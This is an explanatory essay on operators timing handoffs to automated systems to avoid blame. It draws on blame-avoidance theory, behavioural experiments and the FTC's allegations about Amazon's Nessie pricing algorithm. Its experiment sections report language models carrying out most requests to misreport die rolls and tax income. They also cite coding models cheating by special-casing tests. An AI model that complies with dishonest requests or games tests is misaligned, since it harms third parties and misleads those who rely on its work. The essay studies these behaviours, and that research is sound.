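# Handing control to AI to avoid scrutiny: cases, detection and deployment rules

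## What counts as handing control to a machine to escape scrutiny?

Automated systems now do many tasks that people used to do, from setting prices to steering cars, and somebody usually decides when the system is in charge and when a person is. Some people make that decision to avoid blame. They let the system act, or stop it from acting, at moments when doing so hides misconduct or shifts the blame to the system.

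A hypothetical manager handles refund claims for a chain of shops. In one month, the manager receives a hundred claims and personally approves the eighty easy ones. The other twenty come from customers who will probably be refused and complain, so the manager sends those claims to a piece of software, which refuses eighteen. When one of the refused customers protests, the manager can truthfully say that the software made the decision and that no refusal that month bears a manager's name.

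Each of those twenty transfers is a handoff, meaning a switch of control over a task from a person to an automated system, or back. The operator is the person or firm that decides whether the machine is in control. Here the operator is the manager, but it would be the chain if head office had ordered the routing. A sensitive period is a time when outside attention is high or when being found in control would be damaging. It is usually an inspection or an election, but it can also be the few minutes when a contentious claim is waiting for the manager's decision. A timed handoff is one made at a moment the operator chose in order to avoid detection or blame.

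### Four patterns

The refund manager switches the machine on when blame is likely. Customers can see that their claims were refused, but not who was responsible. They cannot tell from the refusal letter that the manager picked out the claims that would go badly and knew what would happen to them.

An organization can also do the opposite and switch the machine off while outsiders are watching. Suppose a lender's software normally rejects applicants in seconds, but the lender has staff make the decisions during the week of an inspection. The inspectors see people deciding carefully. The lender has hidden the act itself, because the inspectors never see the software rejecting applicants as it does the rest of the year.

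Control can also return to a human just before harm occurs. For example, a warehouse vehicle might steer itself towards a stack of shelves and pass control to a remote supervisor one second before it hits them. A control record is a time-stamped record of who or what was in control, and of each switch. If the firm keeps only the last entry, the record will list only the supervisor. That entry is accurate for the moment of impact, but it omits who or what was in control during the half minute in which the danger arose. This hides the role of the automated system and of the firm that deployed it.

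The last pattern is the claimed handoff, in which someone says after the event that the machine was in control. The claim may be true or false, and no switch of control is needed to make it. A false claim hides who acted, and even a true one can hide that somebody wanted the result, because "the software did it" makes the result sound unintended. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) describes how Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when fares rose after a rival's bankruptcy in 2017, and how the head of Germany's cartel office answered that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Lufthansa's explanation may have been accurate, but the official's point was that this would not settle who had to answer for the fares.

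Current theory, as Elston and colleagues (2025) summarise it, holds that an official's denial of a problem fails when plain evidence contradicts it, and that past denials weaken the next one. A claim to have handed control to a machine should likewise be easy to challenge only where there is a good record of who had control.

### Why an operator would bother

Political scientists studied this sort of conduct long before AI could be blamed for decisions. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore shift blame to others, and they sometimes give up discretion even when using it could have won them credit. For example, when a legal formula automatically raises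 state pensions with inflation, no minister has to announce a disappointing figure as a personal decision.

*What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (Hood, 2007) sorts blame avoidance into three types of strategy. The closest to a handoff is the agency strategy, which moves responsibility to another body, often before any trouble has started. Later work separates this anticipatory blame avoidance from the reactive kind, which begins once the accusations are public. Actual handoffs are anticipatory and claimed ones are reactive. This affects what evidence exists, because preparing a handoff can leave behind instructions and settings, while an excuse made up afterwards leaves no record beyond the excuse itself.

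An official who delegates a decision ordinarily gives up the credit if it turns out well. Timing the handoff avoids that loss, because the refund manager can deal with the eighty grateful customers personally and leave only the twenty angry ones to the machine. If that reasoning is right, operators should be most tempted to time handoffs where they can easily switch case by case, and least tempted where automating a task means automating all of it.

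Hood was mainly concerned with openness, and concluded that a transparency rule imposed on people who want to avoid blame may achieve nothing, have side effects or produce the opposite of its intended effect. The lender who brings back human staff for inspection week fits this description, because the inspection changed the lender's behaviour only while it lasted.

The benefit of dodging blame is less certain than the theory suggests. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. But that result concerns deflection the public can see, and a successful timed handoff does not look like deflection. Feier and colleagues found in a laboratory that people shed guilt more easily by delegating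 to a machine than to another person.

### Too little blame, or too much

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, lists four barriers to holding anyone answerable for harm done through computers: the many hands that build a system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the blaming of the computer itself, and an industry that owns software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning. The computer makes a good scapegoat because people tend to stop looking once they have found one cause of an injury, and the computer is often the nearest cause. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the injury but intended nothing. Nissenbaum also recognized that people may fail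 to step forward either because they are avoiding blame or because they are truly puzzled about who deserves it.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from a principle few would dispute, that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having real alternatives. This principle works well for traditional machines. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it as specified takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

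Learning machines disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility because they change their own rules while running. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the firm. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

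*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes something close to the reverse, in which a human takes the blame for what a machine did, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the machine's reputation. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so control passed to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring a computer. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion and gave much less space to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing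 the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

Matthias fears that no human will be answerable for a harm, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be blamed. Both can easily happen in the same accident, because a pilot can get blamed for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. A dishonest operator can exploit either problem. The operator can switch the machine on for the awkward cases, then plead the gap by saying that the system learns and nobody could have foreseen the result. Or the operator can hand control back at the last second, so that whoever is holding the wheel becomes a crumple zone and takes the blame. A rule that guards against only one of these tactics makes the other more attractive to operators.

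Appealing to a responsibility gap is a weaker defence than it looks. If responsibility follows control, as Matthias holds, then an operator who controls the switch is responsible for turning the machine on, however unpredictable it may then be. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Rubel, Castro and Pham go further in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, arguing that announcing a responsibility gap can itself be a way of obscuring one's part in a harm. Almost two decades after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which sounds much more like a problem of power than one of unpredictable machines.

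### Innocent handoffs that look the same

Most automation has nothing to do with escaping scrutiny. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat automation as a human delegating a subordinate task to a computing system. In the ideal case, the system does what the human intended and the human stays fully responsible. An operator who openly automates a whole class of decisions and leaves the system running regardless of who is watching has handed over control, but has not timed the handoff to avoid observers. Customers may still find that they have nobody to complain to. The essay *Accountability Sinks* takes its title from Dan Davies's term for this and illustrates it with a couple who take weekly turns at the dishes. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up and the other feels no responsibility because it is not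 their week, though neither planned for this to happen.

Honest over-reliance is harder to distinguish from an attempt to escape scrutiny. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who rates job applicants with software that does not suit the posts. The officer is poorly trained and short of time, and management is pressing for the tool to be used in every case. If asked for reasons, the officer would give sincere but inadequate ones. This is bad practice, but the officer is not concealing anything. The managers who set the training and deadlines may be the ones avoiding scrutiny, and an investigator who examines only the officer could miss this.

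A handoff made for safety can match the third pattern almost exactly, even in its timing. Control of Flight 447 passed to humans shortly before the crash, and they took the blame. But the loss of airspeed readings triggered that handoff, and it would have done the same on any flight. A useful test is whether the switch would have come at the same moment if nobody could be blamed for the outcome, as it plainly would have on Flight 447.

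This test can miss cases where an operator or manufacturer designs the rule for switching control to avoid blame. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and calls the limits on what autopilots are certified to do both a practical response and a "liability shield". Elish does not accuse anyone of designing the rule for that purpose. If someone had, the evidence would be in design documents written years before the accident, not in the flight log.

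### What a proof would need

Rubel and colleagues give the most exact definition in this area. They say a person launders agency when five conditions hold: the person is morally responsible for some domain, gives another person or process a causal role in it, presents that person or process as neutral or reliable, thereby obscures their own causal role, and as a result fails to give a proper account of what happened. Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee of its known opponents. When colleagues complain, the chair says the committee decided.

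In a second version of the case, the chair expects the same verdict but appoints the committee out of a sincere belief in shared government. The two cases look nearly identical from outside, but the second chair has laundered nothing, because that chair only has to account for setting up the committee.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident. A timed handoff is a narrower category, because the operator must have chosen the moment for a reason. Proving one requires evidence of control, timing, knowledge and motive.

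An investigator first has to establish who was in control, meaning who or what was doing the task at each moment and who had the power to change that, because the rest of the analysis depends on it. These facts alone can show that a claimed handoff was false, but not that the person claiming it lied, since they may have been honestly mistaken about whether the system was on.

Timing means that handoffs fall in sensitive periods more often than the work itself explains. Refusal rates depend partly on case mix, the proportions of easy, hard, urgent and routine cases that each decision-maker received. The refund software refused ninety per cent of its claims and the manager refused none, but the software got the hard claims. Some firms send hard cases to software for a good reason, such as treating similar claims consistently, and their figures would look much the same as the manager's.

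The operator must also have known that the period was sensitive, because otherwise they could not have timed the switch around it. They need not have known exactly what the machine would do. The first chair knew the committee's verdict in advance, but the refund manager needs at most a fair idea of how the software treats such claims, and would gain even without one if customers blamed the software.

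The two chairs differ in motive, which investigators can rarely establish from a log of switching times. An instruction to staff or a message about keeping someone's name off the refusals would establish it. So might a setting with no operational use, such as a switch tied to the inspectors' calendar. Without such evidence, an investigator who has shown control, timing and even knowledge still has only grounds for suspicion, because the second chair would have left the same traces.

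## Does using a machine reduce blame, and do people use it for that?

An operator gains little from a timed handoff unless people blame the operator less when a machine carries out the act. Some experiments suggest that they do, but newer ones suggest the opposite. There is stronger evidence that people behave worse when a machine acts for them. It is harder to show that they use machines to escape blame, because they have other reasons for using them.

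### How people treat someone who delegated

Feier and colleagues tested this with real money at a German university in 2019. Each of their 149 participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles by picking the pattern that completed a sequence. Participants then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another person in the session for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room and showed everyone a chart of the agent's record, so participants had no reason to think the algorithm was better or worse at the puzzles than a person. A third person received a bonus if the answer that counted was right on one randomly chosen puzzle.

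That third person also judged the decision, and could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros). They chose an amount in advance for each case, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and whether the answer was right.

After a good result, delegating made no reliable difference with either kind of agent. After a bad result, participants in the algorithm group gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own wrong answer and 12.96 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm. That gap is worth about 44 cents, and if delegating made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.041). In the group with human agents, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, a gap that chance could easily explain. Participants on average rewarded strangers even after a bad result, so "less punishment" for using the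 algorithm meant a larger reward.

Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but their tests do not quite show that. They tested the machine and human-agent groups separately and found an effect only in the machine group, but did not test whether the two effects differ. Their published p-values imply that the algorithm's advantage exceeds the human agent's by roughly 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that someone who lets a machine fail may fare a little better than someone who fails personally. This is the relevant comparison for an operator like the refund manager, who is choosing between refusing a customer personally and letting the software do it.

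### When the human gets more of the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the reverse. Across four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loan applications. An investigation had found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants or falsifying clients' finances. Some participants read that the second member was a colleague and others that it was an AI system. Nothing in the text indicated which member had gone wrong. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the first member, who was always human.

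In every comparison, participants assigned the human a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI. The smallest increase was from 41 to 48 points and the largest from 51 to about 65. In standard deviations (d), the differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. Participants also took more responsibility when they imagined being the human themselves. In the fourth experiment, they accepted 56 points when working with an AI and 45 when working with a colleague, but 56 was still less than the 64 they assigned to a stranger working with an AI.

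Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants' beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect, nor did feeling that AI threatened their worth at work.

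The researchers find it remarkable that people took on blame despite a well-known habit of excusing themselves. It is less remarkable given that the bank was imaginary and nobody lost pay or a job by moving the slider. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Still, the results of all four experiments go in the same direction, three of them strongly, so the effect is probably real, though it is unclear what a slider of this kind measures.

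### Why the two results can both be right

A slider records shares of responsibility, while the payments in the puzzle experiment record amounts, and a person's share of the blame can rise even as the amount falls. Suppose onlookers feel 100 units of blame towards a team of two people and split it evenly, so that each person gets 50. Told that one member is an AI, they might feel only 70 units and put 64 per cent of it on the human, who would then get about 45. Some evidence suggests that total blame does vary like this. In three studies with 1,153 participants, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people blamed both developers and users heavily for harm done by AI. Participants who thought a machine could deserve blame blamed it as much as they blamed the humans, and those who thought it could not did not blame it.

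The human's role also differs between the experiments. The delegators in the puzzle experiment handed over the whole task, and none of their own answers counted. The bank employee worked alongside the AI, and nobody knew which of them had done what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Participants read about a human user and an AI, one of which told the other to make money. The other independently decided to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the one that did the hacking, whether human or AI. If this holds more widely, a person who hands over the whole act escapes more blame than one who does part of it.

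These two roles match different kinds of handoff. The refund manager passes whole cases to the software and resembles the puzzle delegators. The remote supervisor who receives control of a warehouse vehicle one second before it crashes is much more like the bank employee and could easily become a moral crumple zone. So using a machine could reduce the person's blame in the first arrangement and increase it in the second, and a firm could use either.

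People's judgments of responsibility may also differ from how they punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators gave up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly, some of whom had first read advice from an AI or another person. Evaluators considered a selfish person more responsible if the advice had come from an AI rather than a person, which fits the bank experiments, but they punished both groups equally. They were more lenient towards people who had followed advice to be selfish than towards people who had been selfish with no advice. An AI that recommends the bad option therefore gives some protection from punishment, which is what an operator will mostly care about.

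It also matters whether onlookers can assign the blame to someone else. The puzzle algorithm had no pay to cut, so a participant who blamed it could only punish the human less. A court cannot leave part of the fault unassigned in this way, because somebody has to bear the loss. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 mock jurors cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

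Much of the AI's fault did not end up with the company. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the relevant cases, depending on the counting method, some of it moved to the user or even the victim. That range is too wide to show how large the benefit is, but it suggests that a company can gain when people blame its AI, even when the law does not recognize the AI as a defendant.

On this evidence, using a machine modestly reduces blame for someone who hands over a whole decision, and perhaps not at all for someone who stays involved. The evidence for the modest reduction involves only 44 cents at a German university, so the size of the reduction deserves little weight.

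### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most using a die. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

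In the first study, 152 of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | about 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
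| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three data sets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates as in the first. In the first study, the odds of cheating were 12.6 times as high with training data or a goal as in the other two conditions. In the second, they were 20.1 times as high.

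The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the numbers the machines reported instead of the dial settings. This avoids a problem with the dial, which could exaggerate the results because six of its seven positions count as cheating and an undecided participant may leave it near the middle. Full cheating, which required setting the dial all the way to profit, also became more common.

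Their explanation is that explicit rules force people to spell out the lie, for example by writing that a one should be reported as a six. With a dial, they can ask for profit and let the machine lie without telling it to. If so, the dial may make cheating easier because people are unsure what the machine will do, or because they don't have to describe their own conduct as cheating.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, distinguished between these possibilities in an experiment with 788 participants and the same dial. Some participants could look up what the machine would report at every setting. They tried an average of 7.5 settings before choosing, but cheated about as much as everyone else. On a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (full cheating), their average setting was 4.28, compared with 4.09 for participants without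 this information. Changing the dial's labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average from 4.80 to 3.56, a medium-sized effect, and made complete honesty the most common choice instead of full cheating.

So most of these participants were willing to have the machine cheat even if they knew what it would do, as long as the interface did not call it cheating. The people who could see exactly what the software would do asked it to cheat just as often, which counts against operators who say they would have acted differently if they had understood the software.

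Neither research team let anyone punish the participants, though, and Engelmann and colleagues' participants reported little guilt in every condition. The experiments show how people behave when a machine makes it easier to think well of themselves. An operator who fears customers or regulators may behave differently.

### Machines do what people refuse to do

In Köbis and colleagues' third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The researchers found no reliable evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

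Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating across the die task and a later tax task, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. When the researchers swapped the instructions, so that models received the ones written for humans, the models still complied and many of the humans still refused, so the difference did not arise because people worded their requests to machines more cleverly.

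In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed 35 per cent to the Red Cross, so cheating now hurt a charity they liked. Here they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from people, telling machines to declare 83 per cent of income on average and people 85 per cent. This difference is small compared with the gap in obedience. An operator who wants something improper done gains more from the machine's compliance than from any loosening of their own scruples, and also avoids involving a person who might refuse or talk. Köbis and colleagues note, however, that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence of the cheating.

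The researchers also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. There were three warnings of increasing strength: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. The researchers put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban was at the end of the user's message. Such a ban is hard to rely on in practice, because someone has to foresee the specific misconduct and prohibit it, and an operator who is planning that misconduct will not do so.

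All four of those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. The nearest evidence is about cheating that nobody requested. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 44 model versions that each made 60 attempts at coding tasks. They cheated in 64.4 per cent of attempts, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. Rates differed widely even between versions released in the same month. Of two released in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 1.7 per cent of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 96.7 per cent. These figures cannot replace a new die-roll test, because a model that never cheats unprompted might still cheat on request. But given this variation, it is unsafe to assume that newer models would all obey or all refuse.

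### Whether people delegate in order to escape blame

People can behave worse through a machine without having chosen it for that purpose, and Köbis and colleagues found little sign in their second study that participants had done so deliberately. They had predicted that more people would delegate when the dial or the training data gave them an excuse, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. In the later studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

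In a supplementary experiment, however, participants who could see agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Some people will pick a machine they have already seen produce the result they want, even if they may not seek out machines in general.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people who would rather not decide do turn to a machine. In two experiments, 5,639 participants were asked to choose between donations that would buy a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Depending on their group, they could instead pass the choice to another participant or to an AI. In the first experiment, whose 800 participants were mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 17 per cent passed it to the AI and 6.75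 per cent to a person. In the second, which used much larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 per cent passed it to the AI and 18.3 per cent to a person.

The puzzle experiment had produced a gap of the same size, with 56 per cent delegating to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a human. The difference was not statistically significant, which Feier and colleagues took as reassurance that participants were not exploiting the machine. But with only 149 participants, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference of ten percentage points. The larger experiments suggest the difference may well have been real, although they do not show what caused it.

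To find the cause, Hüholt and Szech made the donation real for some participants in the second experiment and hypothetical for others. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63; d = 0.17). Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Assignment was random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. The researchers infer that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to avoid the decision.

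That is plausible, but the effect is small and the participants' own explanations also fit a more innocent motive. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would decide better, and 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among the few who delegated to a human, 4 per cent said the human would decide better and 44 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Participants may have sincerely believed that the AI would decide better, or they may have believed it because it suited them, and the results fit both explanations. The experiments also differ greatly from covering up misconduct, because participants were avoiding the discomfort of choosing which children to help, and nobody could make money by delegating or be punished for it.

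Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, came closer to isolating the wish to shed responsibility. They used a dictator game, in which one participant divides 10 dollars with a stranger who has no say. The participant could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Around 35 per cent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others.

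Participants with a generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This is evidence against the explanation that selfish people happen to like using it. Those who saw the AI as more responsible for the transfer also used it more. The researchers also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to separate the effect of an intermediary that people see as an agent from the effect of having any intermediary.

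Participants chose both whether to involve ChatGPT and how much to give, so some may have decided on a small gift first and then used ChatGPT to excuse it. That would be at least as strong a sign of blame avoidance. The result is the best experimental evidence that some people will spend extra time to involve a machine because it eases their conscience. It is also close to agency laundering, since the machine visibly takes part in the act while the human makes the decision.

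### Hiding the machine, or pointing to it

Someone who wants a machine to take the blame needs other people to know that it was involved. But Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues found that people delegate slightly more when nobody can tell (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2025). In their main experiment, 2,905 participants played five two-player games for money, with ChatGPT sometimes deciding for one of the players. Participants delegated 38 per cent of the time when the other player could respond to the delegation and 41 per cent when it was hidden (42 per cent in an earlier draft, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, 2024). The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.010, one-sided) but tiny, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

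The likely reason is that people treat someone worse when they know a machine is deciding for that person. In a game of trust, players trusted a human's decision 74 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 62 per cent. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT and offered it less money. When they could not tell which they were facing, they behaved as they did towards a human. Hüholt and Szech mention an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in which onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person.

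The players in these games reacted to a machine before anything had gone wrong, while the leniency in the puzzle experiment appeared only after a bad result, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. If both hold up, an operator would benefit most from hiding the machine at first and mentioning it once there is something to excuse. The lender who puts staff on show for inspection week does the first, and someone who makes a claimed handoff does the second. No experiment here tested the two together.

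### Nobody varied the moment of the handoff

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the point at which a person could hand over control. In the die-roll task, for example, participants instructed the machine once, before the first roll, and it then reported all ten. They could not report the easy rolls themselves and switch the machine on when a lie became profitable.

The puzzle experiment comes nearest to a timed handoff, because participants chose whether to delegate after finishing the puzzles, when they had a fair idea of how they had done. Each additional mistake a participant thought they had made raised the odds of delegating by about half. Like the refund manager, they handed over when they expected to fail. But there is a very strong innocent explanation here, since using the agent was the best way for a participant who had done badly to help the third person. Someone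 with only a record of who delegated and when could not have told that motive from dodging blame.

It therefore remains untested whether people with a queue of decisions would keep the welcome ones and hand off those likely to cause trouble, as the theory of blame avoidance predicts. These experiments also don't show whether onlookers remain lenient once they learn that someone chose when to hand over control. The participants who gave larger tips to delegators were judging a single choice, with no sign that anyone had picked the moment. A customer who found out that the manager sent only the refusals to software might well be angrier than if the manager had refused in person. If so, publishing the control record could discourage timed handoffs without any further penalty. The experiments also don't cover cases where control returns to a human just before harm, or where someone falsely claims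 afterwards that the machine was in charge.

A fairly simple experiment could test the first two of these. Participants would handle forty refund claims, some of them certain to disappoint the customer, and could switch a machine on and off at will. The machine would be exactly as accurate as they were, so they would have no accuracy reason to use it on hard cases. Half the participants would know that customers see only the decision, and the other half would know that customers also see a log of when the machine was switched on or off. If the disappointing claims went to the machine mainly in the first group, blame avoidance would be the most likely explanation. Customers would have to be able to reward good decisions as well as punish bad ones, because otherwise participants would lose nothing by leaving the machine on for all forty claims.

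## How have traders and sellers timed the use of automated systems?

Firms often leave dated records of when they switch automated systems on and off. Records from online retail and share trading suggest that some operators time their systems around outside attention or private knowledge. The evidence ranges in strength from an allegation that no court has yet tried to a criminal conviction.

### How Project Nessie raised prices

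Amazon sells many products itself and hosts other sellers on its website. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon, partly over a pricing algorithm the company called Project Nessie.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon's software normally copied the lowest price it found at a rival store and never went below it. Many rivals used software that copied Amazon's prices. In the early 2010s, Amazon tested what those rivals would do if it raised a price, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".

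The FTC alleges that Amazon built Nessie to exploit this. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $20. Nessie predicts how likely the rival is to follow a price increase. If the likelihood is high enough, Amazon departs from its usual rule and charges $22. It loses some sales until the rival's software detects the new price and matches it. Amazon keeps charging $22, and a shopper who compares the two stores finds the same price at both and has no reason to suspect anything.

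Amazon allegedly considered the lost sales worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 per cent of the time. It also limited and rotated the products that Nessie priced, which the FTC attributes to fear of a customer backlash. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie set, for almost $194 million.

The FTC says Nessie reduced the number of items Amazon sold but added $363 million to its profits in 2015 and $334 million in 2018. Amazon allegedly calculated that the extra profit from 2016 to 2018 was more than $1 billion. The cost to shoppers would be higher, because these sums exclude whatever people overpaid at stores that followed Amazon's prices.

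### Turning Nessie off for the holidays

The FTC alleges that Amazon ran Nessie continuously except during the holiday shopping season and Prime Day, its annual sale. The complaint quotes "increased media focus and customer traffic" as the reason. Once public attention had faded, Amazon allegedly turned Nessie back on and used it more widely to make up for the pause. In January 2017, for instance, it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the 2016 holidays.

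Amazon allegedly turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. The FTC says Amazon paused it the last time, in 2019, only because regulators had begun to look at the company. Amazon then considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to make Nessie more effective. In January 2022 Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's stores business, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

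If the FTC is right, Amazon behaved much like the lender who brings back human staff for inspection week. But when Amazon turned Nessie off, its ordinary price-matching software presumably took over again, so this was a switch between two automated systems and not strictly a handoff, though people still chose the timing. Amazon also had no use for Nessie as a scapegoat, because the plan depended on nobody outside the company knowing about it.

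The quoted reason for the pauses contains two motives. "Media focus" suggests that Amazon feared being noticed, but "customer traffic" could be an ordinary commercial concern. A store that briefly charges more than its rival loses more sales in its busiest weeks, so a retailer with nothing to hide might also suspend risky price increases then. The January expansion fits both motives, because Amazon would want to recover the lost profit either way. A pause during a burst of press coverage in an otherwise quiet month would be much stronger evidence that Amazon was avoiding attention. The 2019 pause comes closest to this, but Amazon explains it differently.

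### Amazon's reply and the state of the case

Amazon's spokesperson, Tim Doyle, said that the FTC had "grossly" mischaracterised an old algorithm, Nessie (Hadero, 2023, *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*). He said that Amazon used it to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the project ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended and ended several years ago. This reply gives a legitimate purpose for the tool and a reason for abandoning it, but does not explain why Amazon would pause it for the holidays. The claim that Nessie did not work as intended is also hard to reconcile with an extra profit of $1 billion, although a tool can fail at its intended purpose and still make money.

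Amazon asked the court to dismiss the claim about Nessie, partly because the FTC can seek an injunction only against a firm that is breaking the law or about to, and Nessie was no longer running. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in its *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). According to the FTC, Amazon had repeatedly switched Nessie off and on, which allegedly helped it avoid attention. The court reasoned that this switching, as described, showed that Amazon was able and willing to turn Nessie back on.

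Amazon also argued that a firm may set its own prices and that rivals may copy them, so long as nobody agrees to fix prices. The court held that such conduct can still be unfair if the firm has an anticompetitive purpose, and that the FTC had alleged one. Judges must treat a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not mean the FTC has proved anything about Nessie.

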